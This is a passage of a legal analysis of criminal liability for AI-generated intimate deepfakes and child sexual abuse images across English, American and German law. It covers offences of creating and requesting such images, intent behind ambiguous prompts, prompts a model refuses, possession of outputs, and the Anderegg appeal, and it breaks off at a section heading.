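English law now has separate offences for the two roles where the image shows an adult. Doughty Street Chambers' *The legal response to AI-generated sexual deepfakes* explains that sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent was already a crime, but creating one and keeping it private was not. Parliament legislated to close this gap in 2025 but let the government choose the starting date. In January 2026, people caused an outcry by using Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to undress real people in photographs. Tom's Hardware reported in *Grok targeted in UK law over sexually explicit AI image generation* that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs the offence would be in force that week. It came into force on 6 February, later than Kendall had said, and the new offences do not apply to earlier acts.

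Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added both offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Under section 66E, a person commits an offence by intentionally creating a "purported intimate image" of someone who does not consent, without reasonably believing that they consent. The image must appear to be a photograph or film of that person, as an adult, in an intimate state. An edited version of a genuine intimate photograph counts only if it shows something intimate that the original did not.

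Section 66F punishes intentionally requesting such an image, "either in general or specific terms". It also covers a request that any such image include or leave out something in particular, and conduct that could reasonably be taken as a request, such as accepting an offer. Reasonable excuse is a defence to both offences if the defendant proves it, and only magistrates' courts can try them.

The request offence is complete as soon as someone asks. It makes no difference whether anyone creates the image, whether somebody else has asked for the same thing, or where the person they ask is. If Nelson's customers had made the same kind of request for images of adults after February 2026, they would have been guilty before he started work.

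It is harder to say which offence a person commits by typing a prompt into an AI system. The law firm Mills & Reeve (2026), in *What does the law have to say about Grok, digital undressing*, asks whether the user, Grok or the company behind it created the images on X. The firm says section 66F would apply to the user even if section 66E did not.

A prompt to an AI model may not be a request under section 66F, which defines a request as one directed to a "particular person or persons", or one made available to other people. A model is not a person. In English statutes "person" normally includes a company, so a prompt to a hosted service could be a request to its operator. But a court might equally say that the user is operating a tool, like someone writing a letter in Microsoft Word, and isn't asking the company for anything. The argument for a request is easier to make if the user posts the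 prompt publicly on X, where other people can read it. If the user runs an open-weight model at home, the prompt isn't directed to any other person.

A technical clause supports the same conclusion. Parliament added section 66F to a list of offences, including conspiracy and incitement, that courts disregard in parts of the law on encouraging and assisting crime. This suggests that Parliament saw requesting as similar to incitement, and only a person can be incited.

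| What the user does | Creating (66E) | Requesting (66F) |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the image from an open-weight model at home | Likely | Unlikely, as no person receives the request |
| Gets the image privately from a hosted service | Likely | Arguable, if the operator is the person asked |
| Gets the image by posting a public prompt to a chatbot | Likely | Likely, as other people can read the request |
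| Sends a prompt that a hosted model refuses | No | Arguable, if the operator is the person asked |
| Asks another human being, who makes the image | Only as an accomplice | Yes |

The better view is that a prompter who gets what he asked for has created it. The "likely" entries under creating depend on courts accepting this by giving "create" roughly the meaning that *Bowden* gave "make". A defendant could object that Parliament would not have needed an offence of requesting if asking for an image already counted as creating it. But section 66F would still cover people who commission an image from another person, and requests that produce no image. The defendant's reading would also leave a person who generates such images at home guilty of neither offence, which Parliament can hardly have wanted.

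If the model refuses, nobody has created an image, and the user is not guilty of attempting to create one, because the English law of attempts does not cover offences that only magistrates can try. He may still be guilty of requesting one, but only if a court accepts that he asked the operator. The same failed prompt to a model on his own computer would probably not be an offence.

### Civil rulings that make the operator responsible

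The best argument against the usual view comes from copyright law. On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts, such as a request for the words of a named song. OpenAI argued that its users were responsible for the outputs.

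The judges disagreed in their ruling (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models' architecture and trained them, and the models had memorised the lyrics. The prompts were simple and supplied none of the content. In the court's view, a user does not become the copier merely by triggering the copying with a prompt, though a user who provokes the output might. HLC's case tracker entry, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists an appeal as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

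The ruling is relevant to criminal law because German civil courts use criminal-law principles to decide who is liable for a reproduction. The Munich court classed OpenAI as the perpetrator (*Täter*) because the company had "control of the act" (*Tatherrschaft*), the test German criminal lawyers commonly use to distinguish a perpetrator from an accomplice.

The same court, LG München I (2026), went further on 31 July 2026 in a first-instance judgment against Suno, which runs a music generator. For each song, GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered the original lyrics, title and style, and the generator had returned recognisable versions of the tune. They sent the same prompt 176 times for one song and four times for another. The judges did not think this provoked the output, because the prompts never changed and gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They added that Suno would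 also be the direct infringer under American copyright law, if that law applied to the outputs.

Many American courts require "volitional conduct" before they hold someone directly liable for copyright infringement, an idea that goes back to *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a federal appeals court in New York held that cable customers, not the cable company, made the recordings when they pressed the record button on a system the company hosted. The judges contrasted asking a human employee for a copy with giving a command to a machine that automatically obeys. By that reasoning, a prompt is a command and the user makes the output. But the cable system recorded a programme that the customer had picked, while a generator supplies nearly everything in the output itself, so the test can also support the view that the user is not the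 maker.

In England, the High Court decided *Getty Images v Stability AI* on 4 November 2025. Getty had dropped its copyright claim about outputs during the trial, so the judge did not rule on who copies when a user enters a prompt. She did find limited trade mark infringement, because early versions of Stability's image generator had sometimes added Getty's or iStock's watermark to pictures. Stability argued that users were responsible for the watermarks, but she disagreed because Stability controlled the training data. She later allowed Getty to appeal on a separate copyright point.

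These rulings do not apply directly to criminal law, mainly because a court can order a company to stop copying without proof that anyone there knew about a particular copy. The Munich judges found that OpenAI had known since at least 2021 that its models memorised training data. But offences of making and creating normally require a state of mind about the image itself, not just knowledge of a general tendency.

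The facts of the Munich lyrics case also differ from those of a fake nude. The lyrics were in the training data and came out almost unchanged. For a fake nude of a private individual, which is not in the data, the user uploads the face and the model contributes only a general ability to draw bodies. Song lyrics are legal to look at, whereas a user who asks for a forbidden image specifies the feature that makes it illegal. Even on the reasoning in the Munich case, that user has probably provoked the output.

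Repeating a prompt also matters differently in criminal law. GEMA's side sent one prompt 176 times, and this did not count against GEMA. If a criminal defendant did the same until a forbidden image appeared, the repetition would be strong evidence of intent.

German prosecutors have to charge individuals, so the Munich analysis would help them against an operator only if somebody there controlled the act and had the required intent. In 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the developers of a companion chatbot at first instance as producers of obscene material, but the decision depended on how they had configured the product. In Germany the Munich analysis may be more useful to the defence. A user who typed a bland prompt could cite it to argue that he never controlled what the model produced.

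### The holiday photo

The user in case A, who asked for a "more glamorous" photo of an acquaintance and got a nude, is in that position. He caused the image to exist in the *Bowden* sense, and the acquaintance did not consent to it. But section 66E requires him to have created an intimate image intentionally, and he can say that he intended only a flattering one. Reeds Solicitors identify the same weakness in prosecutions over images of children when the prompt was vague or non-sexual and the output was unexpected.

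Section 66F raises a similar difficulty, because he must have intentionally requested an intimate image. A request "in general terms" is enough, so a euphemism could qualify, and in Britain "glamour" photography often means topless or nude modelling. A prosecutor would therefore look closely at his other prompts for evidence of what he meant. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 would not apply to him at this stage, because it punishes publishing such images or threatening to publish them, not creating them.

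The argument that the operator is the maker is strongest here, because the prompt was simple and did not mention nudity. But an English court could convict the company under section 66E only if a senior manager had intentionally created the image, and presumably no manager knew that the photo existed. It may be that nobody committed an offence by creating the image, even though both the user and the operator could plausibly be called its creator. Parliament has since added an offence of making or supplying "purported intimate image generators", but that offence covers the tool rather than this image.

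If the user had asked for a nude outright, he would be guilty of creating it, and the operator's position would not change. If he instead saw the nude and pressed the button for another version with the same prompt, it would be much easier to prosecute him for the second image than for the first, because he would then know what the editor was likely to return.

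## What the user must know or intend when the prompt is ambiguous

The user in case A can send the same prompt twice with a different state of mind each time, so a court cannot tell from his words alone what he knew or intended. Courts will often face this problem because people write short prompts that leave a lot unsaid.

A prompt can be ambiguous because its words have both a lawful and an unlawful reading. "Glamorous" can mean better lighting or no clothes, and the dispute is then about which the user meant. In other prompts the words are clear, but the user does not know some fact that decides whether the result is legal. A man who asks for a nude of the woman in a photo may be wrong about her age, whether she agreed, or whether she is a real person. There are also prompts with only one meaning, where the model adds the illegal element, as when someone asks an AI image editor to sharpen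 a blurred portrait and gets back a nude.

The same prompt in Case A is a veiled request if the user hoped for a nude and an innocent one if he wanted better lighting.

### Four situations in three legal systems

The table assumes that each country forbids making the image in question, which is not always true of images of adults.

| Situation | United States | England and Wales | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
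| Explicit request | Guilty: the words show knowledge | Guilty, unless the image shows an adult and the user reasonably believed that the person consented | Guilty: the words show intent |
| Veiled request | Guilty if the user was practically certain what the phrase would return | Adult: guilty if he intended an intimate image. Child: guilty if he knew such an image was likely | Guilty if he thought the result possible and accepted it |
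| Innocent request, illegal result, user deletes it | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Innocent request, illegal result, user keeps, repeats or shares it | Not guilty of making the first image, but he knows what he is doing from then on | The same, and opening a saved child image again counts as making it again | Not guilty of making the first image, but he acts with intent from then on |

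The bottom two rows follow from the rule that a guilty mind must accompany the act. Seeing an illegal image does not make the earlier, innocent request a crime. But anything the user does next is a separate act, done with knowledge. Under *Smith and Jayson*, a user who receives an indecent image of a child by accident and opens the file again the next day, knowing what it is, makes the image a second time.

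The legal systems differ most in how they treat veiled requests. Under American law, the test is what the user knew. According to Just Security, a person normally acts knowingly if he is aware of the facts that make his conduct criminal, even if he does not realise it is illegal. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court held that under the main federal statute on sexual images of children, those facts include the sexual content and the age of the people shown. A user who types a euphemism knowing what it will produce has the required knowledge.

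American prosecutors can also prove knowledge through wilful blindness. The Supreme Court's test, from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), requires that the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. This test fits prompts badly because the picture does not exist when the user presses enter, so he has nothing to check. Its content is a future result, and the *Model Penal Code* requires practical certainty for a person to know a result. Wilful blindness is more useful to a prosecutor once the output exists, for example when someone generates images in bulk, strongly suspects what some of them show, and moves the whole folder to another drive without looking.

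English law has two tests, depending on whether the image shows a child or an adult. For an image of a child, the user must have known that such an image was at least likely, as in *Smith and Jayson*. Gillespie, in *The Fault Requirement of Indecent Photographs of Children*, points out that the courts have never explained why they extended the test to likelihood, and thinks "likely" can be equivalent to recklessness. If the image appears to show an adult, section 66E requires intention.

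The government first proposed limiting the adult offence to people who wanted to cause distress or obtain sexual gratification. It dropped this limit in early 2025, and a justice minister, Lord Ponsonby, promised a replacement with "no additional intent element", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. Making the image as a joke is therefore no defence, though the user must still have intended to create it.

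A prosecutor might argue for a looser test. In *R v W(P)* (2016), which concerned the offence of taking an indecent photograph of a child, the Court of Appeal held that the defendant had to have taken the photograph deliberately but did not have to know that it would be indecent. Gillespie presumes that the court was strict because taking a photograph produces original material. Generating an image also produces original material. If courts read "intentionally creates" in this way, the user in case A would be guilty as soon as the nude appeared, because he pressed the button deliberately and had no belief that his acquaintance consented to a nude.

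That reading is probably wrong. The *Data (Use and Access) Act* attaches "intentionally" to creating a purported intimate image, not to creating an image of any kind. Parliament could also have included recklessness, as it did elsewhere in the same part of the Sexual Offences Act. The offence of sending someone a picture of genitals covers some senders who are reckless about causing alarm.

Under German law, intent depends on the user's attitude to the result, and conditional intent is enough. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues apply this to child sexual abuse images, but their scenarios assume a user who deliberately asks for one, so they don't settle whether a user who makes a veiled request is liable.

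The English and German tests can give opposite answers. Suppose a user thinks a phrase has a 5 per cent chance of returning a forbidden image of a child. If he accepts that risk, a German court could find intent, but an English court could hardly say that he knew the image was likely. If he instead puts the chance at 60 per cent but sincerely trusts that it will not happen, he meets the English test, while in Germany he is at most negligent. In practice a German court would be reluctant to believe him at those odds, especially if he knew the software well. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that technically experienced developers cannot easily claim to have trusted that nobody would misuse their model. The same argument applies to a user who has spent months with one image generator.

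### Mistakes about age, consent and identity

English courts have refused to accept a mistake about age as a defence once the defendant has seen the picture. In *R v Land* (1998), the Court of Appeal reasoned that Parliament could have added this defence when it wrote the others, but did not. The textbook *Rook & Ward on Sexual Offences* disagrees, relying on *B v DPP* (2000), in which the House of Lords held that offences require a guilty mind unless Parliament has clearly ruled it out. Gillespie thinks the courts' strict view is correct as the law stands, though harsh on people who had good reason to think that everyone shown was an adult. The strict view is also hard to reconcile with the test for making an image, which requires the defendant to know that the image is at least likely to show a child.

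A person in a generated picture may have no real age to check, so English law goes by the impression the picture gives. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an image counts as showing an adult if that is the predominant impression, even if some physical features look younger. The Protection of Children Act has a matching rule for pseudo-photographs that give the impression of showing a child. If a user asks for an adult and gets an image of someone who looks under 18, the word "adult" in his prompt is good evidence that he did not knowingly make an image of a child. That evidence will not help him if he looks at the image and keeps using it.

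A mistake about consent is easier to defend. Under section 66E a reasonable belief in consent is enough, and the court judges reasonableness by all the circumstances, including any steps the user took to find out whether the person consented. General consent counts if it covers the particular act. A friend who says "do what you like with my photos" may have consented to an edit that adds a hat, but few magistrates would think it reasonable to take this as permission for a nude.

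Sometimes a user asks for an intimate image of an invented person, and the model returns one with a real woman's recognisable face. He did not intend an image of her, so he should not be guilty under section 66E. If somebody points out the resemblance and he generates more pictures with the same face, he can no longer claim that he did not intend to depict her.

### The pop-up precedent

The closest precedent for illegal content that the user did not ask for is *R v Harrison*, which the Court of Appeal decided in December 2007. Neil Harrison regularly visited adult pornography websites. Some automatically opened pop-ups that contained illegal images of children, and his computer stored copies. His barrister argued that the sites' designers had made these images. The judges rejected this as "contrary to authority and to the ordinary meaning of language", in a passage quoted in SCL's *Pop–ups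 and Child Pornography* (2007).

The remaining issue was what Harrison knew. He admitted knowing that pop-ups would appear on such sites. The jury also had to be sure he knew that the pop-ups on certain sites were likely to be illegal. His barrister complained that the trial judge had not clearly separated these two points. The Court of Appeal accepted that the judge could have been clearer but upheld the convictions, partly because the evidence linked some images to particular sites that Harrison had used before. Gillespie adds that Harrison had admitted searching with a known euphemism for under-age girls, though he denied knowing what it meant.

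*Harrison* makes it harder for a user to escape liability simply by saying that the operator's software added the illegal part. Someone who keeps using a pornographic image generator, knowing that it often returns images of people who look under 18, is in much the same position as Harrison. Most users of AI tools are not in a comparable position.

Harrison's experience was a good guide to what would happen next, because somebody had set up the sites he visited to open pop-up windows and would probably do it again. An image generator produces something new each time, so a user can infer little about the next image from one bad result in a hundred. A first-time user has no experience to rely on, and a photo editor sold for holiday pictures gives him no reason to expect a nude.

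A user can also tell a model what to leave out, which Harrison could not do with a website. An instruction such as "keep her clothes as they are" is strong evidence of innocence. *Harrison* also applied the "likely" test to child images. Under section 66E, knowing that a nude was likely is only evidence from which magistrates might infer that the user intended one. The inference gets stronger as the result approaches certainty, because English law allows a court to find intention where the defendant knew the result was virtually certain.

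### When the model refuses

A user whose explicit prompt is refused may still have committed a crime, because an attempt is usually an offence in itself and he has done everything he can to get the image.

English law punishes an attempt to make indecent images of children if the person intended to commit the offence and did something more than merely preparatory. Pressing enter goes well beyond preparation, and it is no defence that the offence was impossible, for instance because the model always refuses such requests. Courts have long applied this rule to police stings. In *Regina v Jones* (2007), a man wrote graffiti in train stations seeking girls aged 8 to 13 for sex, and a policewoman replied, pretending to be 12. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction even though there was no child.

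But English law requires a stronger mental state for an attempt than for the completed offence. In *R v Pace and Rogers* (2014), a case about handling criminal property, the Court of Appeal held that a person must intend every element of the offence he is attempting, and that suspicion is not enough. On that approach, a user who sends a veiled prompt, knowing that it is likely to produce an indecent image of a child but not aiming for one, is guilty if the model produces the image but not if it refuses.

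The US federal statute on obscene images of children, 18 U.S.C. § 1466A, punishes attempts as severely as completed offences. To prove an attempt, prosecutors must show that the user intended the crime and took a substantial step towards it. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a court judges the facts as the defendant believed them to be, so a user who expected the model to comply cannot rely on its refusal as a defence. He could say that he was only testing the filter, but this is less plausible after forty prompts than after one.

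German law is the harshest on this point. Its provision on child images punishes anyone who "undertakes" to obtain a realistic one, and the Criminal Code defines undertaking an offence as either attempting or completing it. If asking a model for an image counts as trying to obtain it, a refused request is a full offence with the same sentencing range as a successful one. A defendant could reply that nobody can obtain a picture that does not yet exist, though German law generally punishes attempts that could never have succeeded. Conditional intent is enough for an attempt in Germany, so the user with the veiled prompt may be liable there too.

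Where the image is of an adult, English law has no offence of attempting to create it, and it is uncertain whether the request offence covers a prompt to a model. Another offence, not specific to images, might apply. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Communications Offences* explains that it is a crime to send an indecent or obscene message over a public network, which includes the internet. The sender must have intended the message to be indecent or obscene, or been aware of a risk that a reasonable member of the public would see it that way. The offence is complete on sending, even if nobody receives the message. On this wording, a sufficiently explicit prompt to a hosted model could be a crime whether or not the model complied. That would be a strange use of the law, since no human is likely to read the prompt, and prosecutors must show that any interference with free expression is necessary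 and proportionate. A prompt typed into a model on the user's own computer does not travel over a network.

### What prompts and logs can prove

Prosecutors rarely have direct evidence of what a defendant was thinking, so they infer it from the defendant's actions. Gillespie gives the example of Acting Chief Superintendent Williams, a senior London police officer. Her sister had sent her an illegal video over WhatsApp, and forensic examination could not show whether she had watched it. But the chat had been open for at least 12 seconds with a preview image visible, and within a minute of opening it she had tried to ring her sister. A jury convicted her of possession in November 2019, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021.

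Prompt logs usually preserve the user's words in order and with times, so an investigator can see a vague request become more specific. In Hugh Nelson's case, the College of Policing's *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material* reports that the chat data showed police where his creations had started. A log can also show that the user received warnings. If the model refuses a request and explains why, a user who rephrases it will find it hard to claim that he did not know what he was asking for. The refusal is weaker evidence if the first request was lawful, because models also refuse harmless prompts, and rewording one shows only that the user wanted an answer.

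A log shows which account sent a prompt, but not who typed it. Harrison blamed his son for some of the images, and prosecutors rebutted this partly with school attendance records. The logged text may also not be the user's, because some image services use a language model to expand short prompts before passing them to the image model. Investigators need to check who or what wrote an incriminating phrase.

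Repeated attempts are harder to interpret. Suppose a prompt has a 2 per cent chance of producing a nude. One attempt will probably produce nothing illegal, but 50 attempts have about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of producing at least one nude. If a user understands this, his persistence is evidence that he wanted a nude. But people also try again for other reasons, such as badly drawn hands. The first nude looks like what he wanted if he stopped there and saved it, but not if he went straight on until he had a clothed version.

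Edits are probably the best evidence, because someone who edits a picture has normally looked at it and wants something changed. A user who asks for less clothing has removed the ambiguity, while one who asks the editor to put the clothes back has a good argument against the charge. Accepting a suggestion from the software is less clear evidence of intent. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes on Commons Amendments* (2025), a thumbs-up or a "like" can amount to a request for an intimate image. If courts apply that to image editors, tapping a button marked "more revealing" would show intent about as well as typing the words, provided the user had read the label.

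An app may save every output automatically, so a file's presence in a gallery does not show that the user chose to keep it, or even that he saw it. Renaming the file, moving it to a private folder or opening it repeatedly is better evidence that he did. But all of this shows what he thought after the image appeared, and a court has to be cautious about inferring from it what he intended when he wrote the prompt, because some people keep things they did not ask for. Deletion is also ambiguous, since a shocked user and a guilty one may both delete the file, though the shocked one usually does it sooner.

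### The holiday photo in each system

In case A, a user who wanted better lighting and never thought of a nude commits no offence in any of the three systems by receiving one. A user who hoped for a nude is guilty in England under section 66E if the magistrates are sure he meant this, but one word with an innocent meaning is unlikely to make them sure without further evidence. In the United States he has committed no federal offence, because the Take It Down Act does not cover private creation.

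A user who realised that the editor might undress his acquaintance, but did not care, is probably not guilty under section 66E, because the section requires intention and not caring is recklessness. German law treats his attitude as conditional intent, but the conduct may not be criminal there, because the long-standing offences are aimed mainly at spreading such images, not at making them in private. A 2024 EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to punish people who make sexual deepfakes and then make them accessible to the public, but it does not require them to punish someone who keeps the image to himself. If Germany did criminalise private creation, the indifferent user would be guilty unless the statute demanded more than ordinary intent.

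## Who possesses the output

An illegal image usually remains stored somewhere after a model generates it, and a person can be guilty of possessing it without having made it. Possession charges are convenient for prosecutors, who need to prove only that someone knowingly kept the file, not how it got there. For AI-generated content, these charges matter mostly in CSAM cases, because few laws punish people for merely possessing other kinds of material.

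### Control and knowledge

A person possesses a file if they know they have it and control it, meaning that they can open, copy or delete it. Making a file takes seconds, but possession can last for years, so a user who had no guilty mind when the file was made can form one later. A user who got an illegal image from an innocent prompt knowingly possesses it once he recognises it and leaves it in his folder.

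Under the *Model Penal Code*, possession counts as an act only if the person knowingly obtained the thing or was aware of it for long enough to get rid of it. The federal statute on obscene images of children, 18 U.S.C. § 1466A, provides a defence for someone who had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police.

Legal systems differ on how much the person must know about the contents. In *R v Okoro* (2018), the English Court of Appeal held that a defendant must know he has an image but need not know what it shows. He can then try to prove a statutory defence, for example that he had not seen the image and had no reason to suspect it was indecent. American prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew the contents.

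Deleted files make control hard to judge. The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025) concerned an Arkansas man whose hard drive held illegal images of real children in space the computer had freed for reuse. His lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), say in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that there were about 300 images and that he had no software that could open them. The court upheld his conviction on 24 October 2025, treating knowing possession as a question for the jury, which could rely on search terms he admitted using. The English Court of Appeal was more favourable to defendants in *R v Porter* (2006), holding that someone who has deleted an image and cannot get it back no longer controls it.

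### Saving an image and only looking at it

A user who downloads a generated image to his phone plainly possesses it. It is less clear whether he does if he only looks at it and closes the window. In *People v. Kent* (2012), New York's highest court held that merely viewing a web page is not possession of the pictures on it, and the legislature changed the law within months. Federal law on images of real children has covered people who access them "with intent to view" since 2008, but § 1466A lacks this wording. Such wording is rarely necessary in English law, because calling up an image on screen already counts as making it. The German offence covers calling up an image as well as possessing one.

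The *Kent* argument is weaker for image generators than for web browsers. Many hosted services put every output in a gallery where the user can enlarge, download or delete it. A user who knows about the gallery controls a file on somebody else's computer. The operator controls it too, and two people can possess the same thing at once.

### Whether the model contains its outputs

A developer may have no copy of an output but still be able to produce something like it at any time, because it holds the model's weights. One can argue that the developer already possesses the output.

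The argument starts from the statutory definitions. Under § 1466A, a visual depiction includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", and English law has a similar clause for photographs and pseudo-photographs. No court would accept the defence that a compressed image file is only numbers until software unpacks it. A model's weights are also numbers that software turns into pictures, and the developer has that software.

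Some models can also reproduce pictures from their training data. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million images with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, and found about a hundred near-copies of training images. GZERO Media reports that Stanford researchers found 1,679 illegal images of children in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the same model. If a model could reproduce one of those, its weights would hold something close to a stored copy. The Munich court reasoned this way about song lyrics when it ruled against OpenAI in 2025.

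The comparison with a compressed file fails for almost everything else a model can produce. A compressed file always unpacks into the same picture, whereas the weights produce a forbidden picture only if somebody enters a suitable prompt. The weights are also too small to hold many copies. Early versions of Stable Diffusion took up about 4 gigabytes, and the developers trained them on more than two billion pictures, which leaves about two bytes for each picture, enough to store two letters of text. In the Getty case, the English High Court held that Stability's weights did not store copies of the training pictures, though Getty has permission to appeal on that point.

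Knowledge is a further obstacle, because a developer who realises that its model could produce CSAM does not thereby know of any image. If knowing what the model could do were enough, anyone who downloaded a general-purpose generator and understood its capabilities would possess CSAM. Parliament evidently took a different view, since the Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates a separate offence of possessing a generator made or adapted to produce CSAM. That offence would be largely pointless if possessing the weights already meant possessing the images.

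The better view is that the developer of a general-purpose model does not possess what the model might produce. The argument for possession could succeed against someone who knew that a certain prompt reliably reproduced a particular illegal photograph and kept the model as a way to store and retrieve it.

### *United States v. Anderegg*

The leading American case on possessing generated images is *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*. According to the appeals court's opinion (Lee, 2026), Meta, which owns Instagram, reported in October 2023 that a user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated CSAM. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, who had allegedly made the images with Stable Diffusion on his own laptop. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg*, his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them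 of children.

When officials announced Steven Anderegg's arrest in the Justice Department's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*, they promised to pursue people who produce CSAM "no matter how that material was created". But he was charged with obscenity offenses, which do not require a real child. The grand jury indicted him on 15 May 2024 in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2024).

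| Count | Alleged conduct | Statute | Alleged dates | After the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Producing obscene images of minors | § 1466A(a)(1) | 20 October to 28 December 2023 | Stands |
| 2 | Distributing them | § 1466A(a)(1) | 7 October 2023 | Stands |
| 3 | Transferring obscene matter to a person under 16 | § 1470 | 7 October 2023 | Stands |
| 4 | Possessing them | § 1466A(b)(1) | 20 October 2023 to 22 February 2024 | Dismissed |

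According to The Independent, Anderegg argued that he had a right both to possess and to produce obscene material in his own home. In February 2025 the trial judge, James Peterson, agreed about possession and dismissed count 4, but let the other three counts proceed. Prosecutors appealed on 3 March, according to Newser's *Appeal Asks*. On 25 August 2026, before any jury had heard the case, three judges of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, unanimously affirmed the dismissal.

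The dispute was about which Supreme Court precedent governed. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police had found three reels of obscene film in a man's home. The Court held that a state may regulate obscenity but may not punish "mere possession by the individual in the privacy of his own home". To be legally obscene, material must appeal to a prurient interest in sex, show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

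*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) made an exception for images of real children, because punishing people who keep them helps to destroy a market that depends on abuse. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show minors, because no child had taken part in producing them and the ban was not limited to obscene material. Congress responded in 2003 with § 1466A, which requires the material to be obscene.

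| Image | Real child | No real child |
|---|---|---|
| Not obscene | Government may punish possession, even at home | The First Amendment protects it |
| Obscene | Government may punish possession, even at home | Government may punish distribution, but under *Anderegg* not possession at home |

Prosecutors conceded that Anderegg's images did not show an actual child, which put him in the bottom right-hand cell. They first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because his laptop and software had crossed state lines, so the charge concerned interstate commerce and not just his home. In the opinion, which Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces in full, the judges answered that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The prosecutors also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene images of adults. The judges replied that *Stanley* depended on where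 the material was, not on what it showed.

The prosecutors then gave four reasons for treating generated images like real ones. Offenders could use generated images to groom children, and the images might make abuse seem normal. A ban would shrink the market for real images. And investigators could no longer tell real images from generated ones, so offenders might escape conviction and police might waste time searching for children who do not exist. The Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002. On the market argument, for instance, it reasoned that if the two kinds of image were interchangeable, few people would risk prosecution by abusing a real child.

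The 2002 decision left room for a future government to show a stronger link between virtual images and abuse. The appeals judges complained that prosecutors had offered no new evidence and had only restated their old arguments. The judges reviewed the research themselves, but the results were inconclusive. They cited a 2021 federal study in which about 44 per cent of people sentenced for possession had also engaged in aggravating conduct, and a 2012 report that most research did not find that viewing such images causes sexual offences in the absence of other risk factors.

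Judge Lee also wrote a separate opinion, joined by Judge Kolar, that asks the Supreme Court for guidance in a suitable case. It notes that Justices O'Connor and Thomas warned in 2002 that technology might one day make real and virtual images indistinguishable. It also raises an argument that prosecutors had not made. If developers train generators on real abuse images, demand for generated images might feed demand for real ones, which was the concern in *Osborne*. *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*, from the child-protection group PACT, likewise stresses that such images are "not created in a vacuum". This argument looks weak for a general model like the one Anderegg used, whose developers gathered pictures from the web in bulk without seeking out abuse images. It is much stronger against someone who deliberately trains a model on them.

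In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) also called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. No petition from the government was known as of early December 2026. The ordinary deadline was 23 November, although extensions are possible.

### What prosecutors can still charge

The ruling protects less than it seems to, because anyone who has such a file at home has either produced it or received it, and § 1466A punishes both. Count 1 covers much the same weeks as count 4, so a jury could convict Anderegg for creating pictures that he had a constitutional right to keep. The possession charge matters most when prosecutors have the file but cannot prove how the person got it.

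The appeals court did not decide whether *Stanley* protects making an image at home for oneself. Judge Peterson refused to extend it that far, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly called *Stanley* narrow. But image generators make the line between possessing an image and making one harder to defend. In 1969 a man who wanted to watch a film at home needed somebody else to make it, whereas a user who types a description of what he wants to see is doing something close to choosing a film.

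The government's concession about real children sets another limit. The reasoning of *Free Speech Coalition* does not protect a generated image that shows a recognisable child, and the decision expressly left aside altered photographs of real children. The child must be recognisable, so photographs of children in the training data are not enough. In Ohio, a man named Pittman used AI to make girls he had access to appear nude and distributed the results. The Justice Department reported that he pleaded guilty in December 2025 and later received a 14-year sentence.

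The right recognised in *Stanley* is also limited to the home. Later Supreme Court decisions allow the government to punish people who transport obscene material and to seize it at the border, even if the owner wants it only for private use. Anderegg allegedly ran the generator on his own laptop, while a user of a hosted generator gets each image over the internet from the operator's server, so a prosecutor can charge him with receiving it. If he leaves the image in an online gallery, he may not be keeping it in his home. In a Wisconsin state case that WTAQ reported, the evidence included more than 13,000 files from Amazon Photos, a storage service. The defendant, who faces nine counts of possessing virtual images, has pleaded not guilty and raised a First Amendment defence.

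Courts outside the Seventh Circuit's three states need not follow it. In *Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit upheld a second conviction, for receiving three obscene cartoon images, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity whether or not the children are real. This conflicts with the Seventh Circuit less than it seems to, because the charge was receipt, the court did not discuss *Stanley*, and the decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels. On 5 March 2026, Seaton asked the Supreme Court to hear his case, and on 27 March the government gave up its right to respond (Solicitor General, *Waiver*, 2026). His petition is a poor vehicle for settling the law on AI, since his lawyers insist that the images are plainly hand-drawn.

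A federal judge in Ohio disagreed more directly with the *Anderegg* approach. Before the trial of Cody Prater, who had used an image generator, the judge ruled that the Constitution protects neither receiving nor possessing obscene AI images of children. A jury convicted Prater in February 2026 on counts that included both receipt and possession, according to the Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*. The conviction came six months before the Seventh Circuit ruled, and Prater was then still awaiting sentencing.

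### Possession in England and Germany

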